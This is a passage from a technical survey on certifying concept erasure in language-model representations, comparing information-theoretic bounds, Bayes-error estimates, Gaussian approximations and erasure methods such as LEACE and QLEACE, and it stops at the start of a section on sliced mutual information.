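Saillenfest derives a penalty for wrong class predictions in terms of the divergence from the Gaussian target. The penalty's upper limit is of order εd ln(1/α), where ε is the error rate, d is the dimension of the vectors, and α = 10⁻¹⁰ is the minimum the method imposes on estimated densities. The probe on the original BERT vectors had an error rate of 0.6% for gender, which would give about 106 nats per step if we ignore the constants. The label has only 0.69 nats of entropy, so a limit this large is useless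 as a certificate.

The mistakes matter much less than this suggests. Suppose that each class's map sent its true distribution exactly to the target. A wrong prediction changes the output only for the vectors it affects, so each class's erased distribution would differ from the target on at most 0.6% of its probability. The total variation distance between the two classes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, would then be at most 0.012. For a balanced binary label, the mutual information is at most ln 2 times this distance, so at most 0.0083 nats would remain. A held-out sample can also bound the error rate with high confidence.

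Samples can't show that the maps are exact. MUtE fits them from histograms with 1,000 bins per coordinate and stops after a finite number of steps (70 for Bias in Bios). Two 768-dimensional distributions can match in every coordinate those rotations produced and still differ along other directions.

Saillenfest stopped the procedure when a validation probe's accuracy leveled off at the majority-class rate, then evaluated the result with neural-network probes. Because the number of steps is chosen to defeat a probe, the failure of similar probes is weaker evidence of independence. In a two-dimensional simulation, probe accuracy fell to chance from 94% in one setting and from 81% in another, but the misclassified points left visible artifacts in both.

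#### Independence as a training objective

Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it. The encoder produces the erased vector, and the decoder rebuilds the original from the erased vector and the label. During training, they penalize dependence between the erased vector and the label, as measured by the kernel measure HSIC.

Their main theorem assumes that the erased vector is independent of the label, so it doesn't guarantee erasure. If the decoder also reconstructs the original perfectly, then by the theorem the erased vector keeps as much other information as any representation independent of the label could. For imperfect training, they bound how much of the other information survives, but not how much information about the label survives.

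The theorem also assumes that everything worth preserving is independent of the label. This assumption fails for Bias in Bios, where gender and occupation are correlated. In a simulation that gradually increased such a correlation, the probe stayed at chance, but the representation lost the entangled information. This supports the method's robustness, but the evidence for erasure still comes from a probe.

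They test real erased vectors unusually thoroughly. Their main probe has five hidden layers, and they report its highest accuracy over three training runs. They also try other kinds of probe. On a set of tweets balanced between two dialects, where dialect serves as a proxy for race, a four-layer network was right 52.9% of the time, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbor classifier 57.3%. If 57.3% is the true accuracy, at least 0.011 nats of information about the dialect remain, most of which a researcher using only the neural network would have missed.

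Another of their experiments shows how far a probe can fall short. They steered a language model's internal states away from toxicity with an invertible map that matches the means and covariances of the two classes. Invertible maps preserve mutual information, so the altered states carry exactly as much information about toxicity as the originals. But a new probe recovered toxicity from the altered states with 71.3% accuracy, while a probe reached 84.9% after they undid the map.

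Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly. They drew 20 separate subsamples of held-out tweets, computed HSIC for each, and compared it with 500 random shuffles of the labels. If the erased vectors were independent of the label, about one subsample in 20 would fail the test by chance at the 5% level they used. The numbers that failed were:

| Tweets per subsample | First data set | Second data set |
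|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Under independence, ten or more failures would have a probability of about one in 100 million, so some information about dialect remains in both data sets. The test doesn't measure how much. Compared with the original BERT vectors, HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 in one data set and 67 in the other, but those factors can't be converted into nats, because two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC and different mutual information, as the paper proves. Someone who had stopped at 1,000 tweets per subsample would have found no evidence against perfect erasure in either data set.

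## From the error of the best possible classifier to mutual information

Papers on erasure usually report a probe's accuracy rather than an amount of information. The Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier of the label, links the two. It doesn't determine the mutual information, but simple formulas convert it into lower and upper bounds. This suggests another way to certify an erasure: estimate the Bayes error and convert it into bounds in nats. The conversion is easy, but estimating the Bayes error requires knowledge that samples can't supply.

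### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano derived his inequality in the early 1950s. It limits how much uncertainty about the label can remain if some classifier guesses it from the vector with error rate ε:

H(Z|X) ≤ h(ε) + ε ln(K − 1),

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. A short proof, as in *Quantum information theory*, uses a variable E that is 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right:

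1. The vector and the true label together determine E, so H(Z,E|X) = H(Z|X).
2. Taking E first and the label second, the same quantity is H(E|X) + H(Z|E,X).
3. The first term is at most h(ε), because seeing X can't increase the average uncertainty about E.
4. If the guess is right, no uncertainty about the label remains. If it is wrong, K − 1 classes are left, with an entropy of at most ln(K − 1). The second term is therefore at most ε ln(K − 1).

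Subtracting both sides from the label entropy gives

I(X;Z) ≥ H(Z) − h(ε) − ε ln(K − 1).

For a binary label, the last term is zero. In the experiments of Avitan and colleagues, a nonlinear probe still predicted gender from Llama-3.2-3B representations with 88.9% accuracy after LEACE. The label entropy was 0.690 nats and h(0.111) is 0.349 nats, so the representations still contained at least 0.34 nats of information about gender, about half the maximum possible. This bound treats the measured accuracy as exact.

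A probe with accuracy close to chance guarantees very little mutual information. For a balanced binary label, an accuracy of 52% guarantees only 0.0008 nats, because near chance the bound is roughly twice the square of the advantage over 50%. If the 52% comes from 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a true accuracy of only 50.5% with 99% confidence, which reduces the bound to 0.00005 nats. The bound is still positive, which is enough to conclude that the erasure is imperfect. A cross-entropy certificate from the same test set has a margin of 0.07 nats, so it would not have detected a signal this weak.

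### The Hellman–Raviv bound

An inequality in the other direction is needed for an upper limit on the information. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that the Bayes error e is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. In nats,

H(Z|X) ≥ 2e ln 2, and therefore I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z) − 2e ln 2.

Their paper gives the bound as P(e) ≤ I/2, where I is the conditional entropy (the "equivocation"), not mutual information.

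Suppose that, given a vector, the two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p. The best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to ½ at p = ½, then falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 1. Half the entropy in bits is a concave function of p that equals this error probability at p = 0, ½ and 1 and is larger everywhere else. Averaging this inequality over all vectors gives the bound.

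Hellman and Raviv extend the two-class bound to K classes by induction. They merge the most likely class with one other class. The bound for K − 1 classes then applies to the error of guessing the merged class, and the two-class bound applies to the error of choosing between its two members. The two errors add up to the error of the original guess, and the two entropies add up to the original entropy.

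The result has several other discoverers. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) also credits Baladová, and Chu and Chueh.

### The range for a balanced binary label

For two equally likely classes, the two inequalities together give

ln 2 − h(e) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − 2e) ln 2.

Every pair of values that satisfies this is possible for some distribution.

| Bayes error | Least information (nats) | Most information (nats) |
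|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3.7% | 0.535 | 0.642 |
| 5% | 0.495 | 0.624 |
| 20% | 0.193 | 0.416 |
| 30% | 0.082 | 0.277 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.139 |
| 48% | 0.0008 | 0.028 |
| 49.3% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The equal-mean example, with class covariances I and 1.2 I, has a Bayes error of 3.7% and 0.597 nats of mutual information, near the middle of the range possible at that error. The toy table of two values and two genders has a Bayes error of 30% and 0.086 nats, close to the minimum possible at that error.

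Where the mutual information falls within its possible range depends on how the errors are spread over the vectors. With a Bayes error of 5%, the information is at its minimum of 0.495 nats if every vector leaves the same 95 to 5 odds between the labels. It reaches its maximum of 0.624 nats if nine vectors in ten determine the label and the tenth leaves both labels equally likely.

Near perfect erasure, the upper and lower bounds on the mutual information differ by a large factor. To certify that at most 0.01 nats remain, (1 − 2e) ln 2 must be at most 0.01, so the Bayes error must be at least 49.3%, which means that no classifier can exceed 50.7% accuracy. A distribution with that Bayes error might carry only 0.0001 nats, but the error rate alone can't establish this.

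The conversion also works in reverse, turning a certified upper bound in nats into a limit on accuracy. If at most 0.01 nats of information about a balanced binary label remain, Fano's inequality limits every classifier to 57.1% accuracy. At 0.02 nats, the limit is 60%.

### More than two classes

With many classes, the Hellman–Raviv bound becomes too loose to certify an erasure. If the 28 occupations were equally common and an eraser removed all information about them, the Bayes error would be 27/28, or 96.4%, but the bound would still allow up to 2.0 nats of mutual information.

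Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, found the best possible bounds for any number of classes. They first considered a single list of class probabilities whose largest entry is 1 − e. Its entropy is highest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally, which gives Fano's inequality. Its entropy is lowest when as few classes as possible share the probability. For an error of 60%, the lowest-entropy list is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

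Different vectors leave different class probabilities, so the conditional entropy and the Bayes error are both averages over such lists. Averaging can bring the entropy down to a chain of straight segments. These connect the points where i classes are equally likely, with an error of (i − 1)/i and an entropy of ln i. If the Bayes error lies between (i − 1)/i and i/(i + 1), the bound is

H(Z|X) ≥ ln i + i(i + 1) ln((i + 1)/i) · (e − (i − 1)/i).

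For errors up to 50%, i is 1 and this bound is the same as the Hellman–Raviv bound, but above 50% this bound is tighter. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) credits a piecewise linear bound of this kind to Kovalevskij.

For the 28 equally common occupations, a Bayes error of 80% is consistent with mutual information between 0.20 and 1.72 nats. It reaches 1.72 nats when each vector narrows the occupation down to five equally likely candidates. Hellman and Raviv's formula gives a looser upper limit of 2.22 nats. The tighter limit correctly falls to zero at a Bayes error of 96.4%, the error rate of random guessing.

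Feder and Merhav also give a simpler bound, H(Z|X) ≥ −ln(1 − e), which is exact only at the corners of the chain. For K equally common classes it becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ ln(best accuracy ÷ chance accuracy).

A limit of 0.01 nats therefore requires the best classifier's accuracy to be at most about 1.01 times chance. For 28 occupations, chance is 3.57%, so accuracy must not exceed about 3.61%.

### Why a failed probe gives no upper bound

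A probe's error rate is at least the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. Fano's inequality holds for any classifier's error, so a probe's error still gives a valid lower bound on mutual information, though a poor probe gives a weaker bound than a good one.

The Hellman–Raviv upper bound is valid only with the Bayes error or a value known to be below it. A probe's error is too high, and because the bound falls as the error rises, substituting it can give a result far below the true information. In the equal-mean example, the linear rule that is right 51.1% of the time would give an "upper bound" of 0.015 nats, although the vector carries 0.597 nats.

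More test data or more failed probes would not fix this, because even the best probe's error rate is only an upper bound on the Bayes error.

### Unbalanced labels

When one class is more common than the other, even a known Bayes error can hide a good deal of information. Suppose that 10% of people have some condition. A feature of the vector splits them into two equal groups, and the rate is 5% in one group and 15% in the other. The best guess is "no" in both groups, so the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10%, exactly that of always guessing the majority class. But the average entropy within the groups is 0.3106 nats and the label entropy is 0.3251, so the vector carries

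I(X;Z) = 0.3251 − 0.3106 = 0.0145 nats.

People in the second group are three times as likely to have the condition as people in the first, which an insurer would want to know. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because the probability of having the condition is at most 50% for every vector.

In a more extreme example, a vector could rule out the condition for 80% of people and leave a 50% chance of it for the other 20%. The best classifier would still do no better than guessing the majority class, but the information would be 0.186 nats, or 57% of the label entropy. That is also the most the Hellman–Raviv bound allows at this error rate, so no formula based on the error alone could give a tighter upper bound. *Analytical Bounds* does use the frequency of the rarer class, but to tighten a limit on the error for a given conditional entropy.

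The problem also affects nearly balanced labels. For gender in Bias in Bios, even if we proved that no classifier could beat the majority rate of 53.5%, the mutual information could still be as high as 0.046 nats.

Balancing the test set makes accuracy more sensitive. In the first example, if the researcher draws equal numbers of people with and without the condition, guessing "yes" for the second group and "no" for the first is right 63.9% of the time. Fano's inequality then implies that the vector carries at least 0.039 nats about the label in the balanced population. Cross-entropy would detect the difference without rebalancing, because a probe scores better by predicting 5% and 15% for the two groups than by predicting 10% for everyone.

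### Nearest neighbors as a bound on the Bayes error

At least one classical result does turn an observed error rate into a lower bound on the Bayes error. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied the rule that gives each vector the label of its nearest neighbor in the sample. With unlimited data, the neighbor is so close that it has the same class probabilities, p and 1 − p, as the vector itself. Its label is then an independent draw from those probabilities, and the two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If R is the average of this over all vectors, then for two classes

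e ≤ R ≤ 2e(1 − e).

The rule's error is thus at most twice the Bayes error. Cover and Hart describe the nearest neighbor as containing half the classification information in an infinite sample, but the "half" refers to error rates and not to nats. Solving the second inequality for e gives

e ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − 2R)).

Converting this into nats in two steps is wasteful. For a limit of 0.01 nats, R would have to be at least 49.99%, and confirming that with 99% confidence would take over 200 million test examples even after a perfect erasure. A direct conversion is much better. The entropy of a binary label with probabilities p and 1 − p is at least 4p(1 − p) ln 2, so for a balanced label

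I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − 2R) ln 2.

Now R only has to be at least 49.3%, which about 44,000 test examples could confirm.

R is the error rate with unlimited data, and the observed rate can be very different. In the equal-mean example, R must lie between 3.7% and 7.1%, but with any realistic sample the rule is wrong half the time. The formula would then give an upper bound of zero, when the mutual information is 0.597 nats.

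Other estimators that rely on distances also have this problem. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (2018) explains that the Bayes error is hard to estimate directly because its formula takes the minimum of two densities, and this minimum has a sharp corner where the densities cross. A common substitute is the Henze–Penrose divergence, a smooth measure of the difference between two distributions. Its estimator connects all the vectors into a tree of minimum total length and counts the edges that join different classes. In the paper's three experiments, the estimator's error fell more slowly with sample size in higher dimensions.

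*Learning to Benchmark* (2019) instead uses an estimator that counts points in small balls, and proves that its mean squared error is of order N^(−2γ/(γ + d)), where γ measures how smooth the densities are and d is the number of dimensions. With γ = 1 and d = 768, halving the typical error at this rate would take about 10²³¹ times as many samples.

### Generative models

*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) avoids distances by fitting a *normalizing flow*, an invertible neural network that turns simple Gaussian vectors into realistic data. Invertible maps don't change the Bayes error, because a classifier can always undo them, so the fitted model has the same Bayes error as the Gaussians it started from. This error has an exact formula for two Gaussians with the same covariance, and the paper uses numerical integration for more classes. In a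 check with 784 dimensions and two classes, the integration agreed closely with the exact formula.

This computes the Bayes error exactly only for the model, so estimating the true Bayes error remains a problem. If a model fitted to the equal-mean example gives both classes covariance 1.1 I, its Bayes error is exactly 50%, while the true Bayes error is 3.7%.

For a balanced label, the Bayes errors of the fitted model and the real data differ by at most the total variation distance between each fitted class distribution and the real one, averaged over the two classes. If the model's own Bayes error is 50%, certifying that the mutual information is at most 0.01 nats would require that average distance to be below 0.0072. For any event, however complicated, the model's probability could then be wrong by only about 0.7 percentage points on average over the two classes. Samples alone can't establish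 that a model of continuous vectors is this accurate. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) also describes the flow method as prohibitively memory-intensive for high-dimensional data.

### Soft labels

Another method estimates the Bayes error without using the vectors, so their dimension doesn't matter. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) assumes that each example comes with a *soft label*, the exact probability c that it belongs to the first class. The Bayes error is then the expected value of the smaller of c and 1 − c, and the sample average is an unbiased estimate of it. After a perfect erasure of a balanced label, about 11,000 exact soft labels would be enough to certify a limit of 0.01 nats.

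Errors in the soft labels make the simple average too low. If the true probability is 0.5 and the recorded values are 0.4 and 0.6, the smaller of the two class probabilities is 0.4 both times instead of 0.5. The paper corrects this with an extra binary signal for each example that indicates which class is truly more likely. The estimator then doesn't have to infer the more likely class from the noisy value, so errors that average to zero cancel out.

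Soft labels are hard to get for erasure because they have to be the class probabilities given the *erased vector*, and nobody can read those off a list of 768 numbers. A probe's outputs can't replace them, even if the probe is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among vectors to which it gives a probability of 70%, exactly 70% belong to the class. A probe that always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores the vector. In general, if a probe is calibrated, the average of its smaller class probability equals its own error rate, which again can't be below the Bayes error.

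Human judgments of the original text give a valid bound in principle. If a panel's vote shares were the exact probabilities of the label given the text, they would give the Bayes error from the text, which is a lower bound on the Bayes error from anything computed from the text without access to the label. This bound is useful only if the text reveals little about the concept. Most biographies make the person's gender obvious, so the Bayes error from the text is near zero and the resulting upper limit on the information is close to H(Z).

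### No guaranteed rate of convergence

No estimator can avoid such failures on every distribution. For any fixed sample size and any estimator of the Bayes error of a binary label, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by at least about 25 percentage points on average. Always answering 25%, without looking at the data, has the same worst-case error. The proof, which resembles the cell construction for upper bounds, compares coin-flip labels with labels that a hidden table fixes for each vector.

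A larger sample helps for any fixed distribution, because the error of some classifiers converges to the Bayes error whatever the distribution, and a held-out test can estimate that error. But Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no estimator of the Bayes error has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any estimator and any sequence of accuracy targets that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the estimator's average error exceeds the target at infinitely many sample sizes.

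Their theorem holds even when X takes only whole-number values, so there is no guarantee just because texts, and the vectors a deterministic network computes from them, are countable. A guarantee requires a limit on how many values matter, such as the 256 codes that made counting work, or an assumption about the shape of the class distributions.

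## Gaussian and moment-based estimates after class means are matched

The simplest assumption is that each class distribution is Gaussian. A mean vector and a covariance matrix then describe a class completely, so once LEACE has made the means equal, any remaining information about the label must come from differences between the covariances. A short formula bounds this information, but it depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption and requires a great many samples in 768 dimensions.

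### The log-determinant bound

Mutual information is the entropy of the pooled vectors minus the average entropy within the classes:

I(X';Z) = h(X') − Σ p(z) h(X'|z).

A Gaussian in d dimensions with covariance matrix C_z has entropy ½ ln det C_z plus a constant that depends only on d. The pooled vectors follow a mixture of Gaussians, whose entropy has no simple formula. But a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so h(X') is at most ½ ln det C plus the same constant, where C is the covariance of the pooled vectors. The constants cancel, which leaves

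I(X';Z) ≤ G = ½ ln det C − Σ p(z) ½ ln det C_z.

If the class means are equal, C is simply the weighted average of the class covariances. In the equal-mean example these are I and 1.2 I, so C is 1.1 I and

G = 384 ln 1.1 − 192 ln 1.2 = 36.60 − 35.01 = 1.59 nats.

The difference-of-entropies estimate gave the same figure with a Gaussian model of the pooled vectors. This figure exceeds the label's entropy, so it is useless as an upper bound. It is too high because the mixture is far from Gaussian. The mixture's squared lengths cluster around 768 and 922, while those of a Gaussian with covariance 1.1 I would cluster around 845.

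The bound becomes much tighter as the class covariances approach each other. If the second class had covariance 1.02 I, G would be 0.0188 nats and the true mutual information about 0.0185 nats. So for Gaussian classes, the bound is most accurate when little mutual information remains, which is when it would be used to certify erasure.

A better-known Gaussian formula cannot measure the information that remains after linear erasure. It treats both variables as *jointly* Gaussian and gives −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²), where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations, the correlations between the best-matched linear combinations of the two variables. Linear erasure makes all these correlations zero when one variable is the concept label, so the formula returns zero for any linearly erased representation. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman,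 2025) uses the formula as a benchmark for neural estimators. The formula matched the true value on ten-dimensional Gaussian variables but failed when one variable was cubed, although cubing is invertible and therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged.

### Bounds from pairs of classes

Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, bound the entropy of a mixture using only a distance between each pair of its components. When the components are the classes, subtracting the average class entropy turns their result into bounds on mutual information. Both have the form

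−Σᵢ p(i) ln Σⱼ p(j) e^(−D(i,j)),

where i and j run over the classes. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of class i from class j, this is an upper bound. If D is the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫ √(p(x|i) p(x|j)) dx, it is a lower bound. Neither can go below zero or above H(Z).

For two Gaussians with the same mean, the distances are

- Bhattacharyya: ½ ln det((C₁ + C₂)/2) − ¼ ln det C₁ − ¼ ln det C₂;
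- Kullback–Leibler: ½ [ln det C₂ − ln det C₁ + tr(C₂⁻¹C₁) − d].

With two equally likely classes, the Bhattacharyya distance equals G, so it is 1.59 in the equal-mean example. The lower bound is −ln(½ + ½e^(−1.59)) = 0.51 nats. The two Kullback–Leibler divergences are 6.01 and 6.79 nats, which give an upper bound of 0.691 nats. The next table compares this case with the case where the second covariance is 1.02 I. All values are in nats and come from direct calculation.

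| Second class | Pairwise lower bound | True value | Pairwise upper bound | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 I | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.691 | 1.59 |
| 1.02 I | 0.0094 | 0.0185 | 0.037 | 0.0188 |

When classes are nearly identical, the pairwise lower bound is about half the true value and the upper bound is about twice it. The bounds become exact when all classes are either identical or very far apart. Kolchinsky and Tracey saw the same pattern with mixtures of 100 Gaussians in ten dimensions. Their bounds were closer to the true entropy than older formulas were, but were loosest at intermediate distances between the Gaussians.

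For a label with a few Gaussian classes, simulation is simpler than either bound. A researcher can draw vectors from the fitted Gaussians and average ln[p(x|z)/p(x)], which gives 0.597 nats in the equal-mean example. The pairwise bounds are more useful when a single Gaussian fits a class badly and each class becomes a mixture of many. Let M be the component that a vector comes from. Since the component determines the class,

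I(X';Z) = I(X';M) − I(X';M|Z).

An upper bound on the left-hand side then requires the upper bound for the first term and the *lower* bound for the second. Using upper bounds for both terms would give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the left-hand side.

### Sampling bias in the covariances

So far the covariances have been known exactly. Estimated covariances make G too large, even when the classes are identical. To see by how much, rescale the vectors so that their true covariance is I, and write the covariance of a sample of n vectors as I + E. For small errors,

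ln det(I + E) ≈ tr E − ½ tr E².

The first term averages zero. The second sums the squared errors of all d² entries. For Gaussian data, these average 1/n off the diagonal and 2/n on it, so their sum is d(d + 1)/n on average, and the estimate of ½ ln det is too low by about d(d + 1)/(4n).

A class with N_z of the N vectors has weight N_z/N in G. The weight cancels the class size, so each class contributes d(d + 1)/(4N) to the error, however rare it is. The pooled covariance contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. With K classes,

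bias ≈ (K − 1) d(d + 1)/(4N).

With a binary label and 10,000 vectors of 768 dimensions, the bias is 14.8 nats, more than 20 times the label's entropy. A calculation that doesn't assume small errors gives 16.0 nats. Reducing the vectors to 50 dimensions lowers the bias to 0.06 nats. Reaching 0.01 nats in 768 dimensions would take about 15 million vectors.

Abdelaleem and colleagues note that correlation matrices are reliable when there are far fewer dimensions than samples. Here the ratio is under 8% (768 dimensions to 10,000 samples), but that isn't enough because the bias depends on the square of the dimension.

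This problem gets worse with more classes. If 10,000 vectors are split equally among 28 occupations, each occupation has about 357 vectors, fewer than the number of dimensions. Every class covariance then has determinant zero, and G is infinite.

For Gaussian data the bias is known, so one can subtract it, leaving a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.04 nats for a binary label. If the classes really were Gaussian, 10,000 vectors would be enough to certify after a perfect erasure that at most about 0.1 nats of mutual information remain, which no distribution-free method can do.

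But the correction depends on the data being Gaussian. For other distributions, the d(d + 1) in the bias becomes E‖x‖⁴ − d, where x is the rescaled vector. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 5% of its mean. If it were 20% in the actual representations, the bias would be 0.55 nats larger than the correction assumes. An analyst who subtracted the Gaussian figure after a perfect erasure would wrongly report that most of the label's information remained.

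### Shrinkage and principal components

*Shrinkage* reduces the noise in a covariance estimate by averaging it with a simpler matrix. The choice of that matrix can decide the result.

In the equal-mean example, replacing each class covariance by a multiple of I is ideal because the true covariances have this form. Each class then has one number to estimate instead of 295,296, and the bias drops to about 0.00005 nats. If the classes had the same total variance but spread it over different directions, the same shrinkage would make them look identical.

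Shrinking each class covariance toward the pooled covariance removes signal along with noise. With 90% weight on the pooled matrix, the differences between the class covariances shrink to a tenth. G depends roughly on the square of those differences, so its bias falls from 14.8 to about 0.15 nats, and its true part falls from 1.59 to 0.016 nats. The true part is then far below the 0.597 nats that the vector carries, so a researcher could no longer treat G as an upper bound.

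Principal component analysis (PCA) is meant to reduce the bias by keeping only the directions in which the pooled vectors vary most. In the equal-mean example, no direction varies much more than the others. Any 50 directions together carry about 0.09 nats, so keeping only 50 discards about five-sixths of the information.

PCA can also discard all the information about the label. Suppose the classes differ only along one direction, where the variance is 0.0001 in one class and 0.01 in the other, and all other directions have variance 1. The pairwise lower bound shows that this direction carries at least 0.32 nats about a balanced label, but PCA drops it first. This loss is more likely after an eraser has removed high-variance signals of the concept. Abdelaleem and colleagues raise a similar objection to estimators that compress two variables separately, because the compression can lose information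 the variables share.

### Equal covariances, different distributions

The Gaussian assumption can also fail completely. Suppose the vectors follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, and the label records whether the number of negative values among the first three coordinates is odd or even (an exclusive-or pattern). Any two of the three signs give no information about the label, but all three determine it, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats.

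Both classes have mean zero and covariance I. Flipping the signs of the first two coordinates does not change whether the number of negative values is odd or even, so each class keeps its distribution. But the flip changes the signs of x₁, x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, so their averages must be zero. Flipping other pairs shows the same for the other coordinates and products of two different coordinates.

G and the upper and lower pairwise bounds are therefore all exactly zero. The classes first differ in a third-order moment, the average of x₁x₂x₃, which is 0.51 in the even class and −0.51 in the odd class.

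Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove the general rule behind this case. If every class has the same moments up to order n, no probe whose scores are polynomials of degree n can get lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction. The converse also holds for cross-entropy. A quadratic probe therefore can't beat a constant prediction on the exclusive-or pattern, but a cubic probe can.

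### When the Gaussian formula is a bound

With exact covariances, G is a difference-of-entropies estimate that uses Gaussian models. It is therefore too high by the error of the pooled model and too low by the average error of the class models, which gives three cases:

| What is Gaussian | What G is |
|---|---|
| Every class | An upper bound |
| The pooled vectors | A lower bound |
| Neither | Possibly too high or too low |

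The exclusive-or pattern belongs in the second row because its vectors are exactly Gaussian when pooled but not within each class. Real representations belong in the third. Checking that each of their coordinates looks Gaussian within each class wouldn't be enough to put them in the first row, because every coordinate, and every pair of coordinates, is exactly Gaussian within each class of the exclusive-or pattern too.

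Gaussians fitted to the classes always give one valid lower bound on the mutual information. Bayes's rule turns them into a probe whose log-odds are a quadratic function of the vector, and evaluating any probe on held-out examples gives such a bound.

### Erasers that match covariances

If covariances give the concept away, an eraser can match them too. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derive the smallest affine change that gives one class the mean and covariance of another. They designed it for *steering*, which moves a model's internal states toward a chosen class, such as non-toxic text. It leaves the target class alone and maps each vector of the source class to

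x' = W(x − μ₁) + μ₂, with W = C₁^(−½) (C₁^½ C₂ C₁^½)^½ C₁^(−½).

In the equal-mean example, W lengthens each vector in the narrow class by about 9.5% (a factor of √1.2). Because both classes are Gaussian, they then have the same distribution, and the mutual information is zero. In the exclusive-or pattern, W is the identity, so the mutual information stays at 0.693 nats.

The map also requires a class label for each vector. For gender in biographies, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network's predictions, which were right 96.8% of the time. Classification errors leave some mutual information even when the map itself is perfect. Suppose that the best possible classifier, with its threshold at a squared length of 840.1, is used to select which vectors to stretch in the equal-mean example. After stretching, practically every vector with a squared length still below 840.1 comes from the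 narrow class, and practically every vector above 1,008.1 comes from the wide class. Together these make up 3.7% of all vectors, so at least 0.026 nats of mutual information remain. The total variation distance between the classes limits the mutual information to at most about 0.051 nats.

Singh and colleagues prove that matching means and covariances makes the average squared distance between two vectors the same within a class as across classes. They also looked at each biography's 128 nearest neighbors and found that about 52% shared its gender, the rate expected by chance. As they point out, the theorem concerns averages over all pairs and doesn't rule out bias in local neighborhoods. In the exclusive-or pattern, nearby vectors tend to share a label, but only if the distance uses few coordinates besides the three that form the pattern.

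They also trained a classifier to predict occupation from BERT vectors and compared how often it recognized men and women in the same occupation. The typical gap was 0.155 before any edit, 0.137 after LEACE and 0.093 after matching means and covariances. Vectors can be independent of gender overall and still differ between men and women within an occupation, so the remaining gap doesn't by itself prove that the vectors still contain information about gender.

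Quirke and Belrose developed QLEACE, an eraser that gives every class the same mean and covariance, chosen to minimize the average squared change to the vectors. In the equal-mean example, the target covariance is 1.098 I, so QLEACE stretches the narrow class by 4.8% and shrinks the wide class by 4.4%.

Because QLEACE uses the true labels, its edit can add information about them. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −1, 0 and 1. It is zero half the time in the first class and a quarter of the time in the second, and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. The variances are 0.5 and 0.75, and the coordinate has 0.034 nats of mutual information with a balanced label. To equalize the variances, QLEACE changes ±1 to ±1.11 in the first class and ±0.91 in the second. Every nonzero value now determines the class, so the mutual information rises to 0.454 nats.

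Neural networks can learn to use such traces. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on data edited by QLEACE and measured description length, here the area under the learning curve, which is lower when the classes are easier to learn. On normalized CIFAR-10 photographs, editing raised the description length from 7.14 to 11.41 for a simple feedforward network but lowered it from 5.09 to 1.67 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network. They call this decrease *backfiring*. In their main experiments, the loss of the more sophisticated networks stayed high for about 16 epochs, then dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited data.

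ALF-QLEACE, the approximate version of QLEACE, applies the same projection to every vector, so it can't add information about the label. After LEACE, it repeatedly removes the direction along which a class's covariance differs most from the average. This works well if the difference lies in a few directions. In the equal-mean example, the difference is equally large in all 768 directions, so removing ten lowers G by only about 1%.

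In tests by Avitan and colleagues, a nonlinear probe could still find information about the concept after LEACE and the removal of two such directions. Their full method, MANCE++, follows these steps by repeatedly training a probe and moving each vector to weaken the probe's signal, but only in directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary. They allowed accuracy on a second concept, which they wanted to preserve, to fall by up to 5 points. In 34 of the 38 combinations of model and concept that stayed within this limit, a new probe scored within half a point of the majority rate. This result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they chose the stopping point for each combination using the probe's accuracy on the test set.

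The probe's training may also have ended too soon. Networks tend to learn differences in means and covariances before higher-order ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested networks at several stages of training on synthetic data that matched only the low-order statistics of the real data. The networks did well on this data early in training and worse later. Avitan and colleagues trained their probes for at most 200 steps, stopping earlier if progress stalled. For a vector whose class means and covariances already match, a much longer training run would be a fairer test, because only higher-order differences remain.

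## Mutual information averaged over low-dimensional projections

*Sliced mutual information* projects the vectors onto random directions, one at a time, and averages the information about the label over the projections. In 768 dimensions, nearest neighbors are misleading and covariance matrices take millions of vectors to estimate, but methods that rely on them work well on a single number. An ordinary sample is therefore enough to estimate the average well. However, the average can be hundreds of times smaller than the mutual information between the whole vector and the label.

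### Slicing the vector

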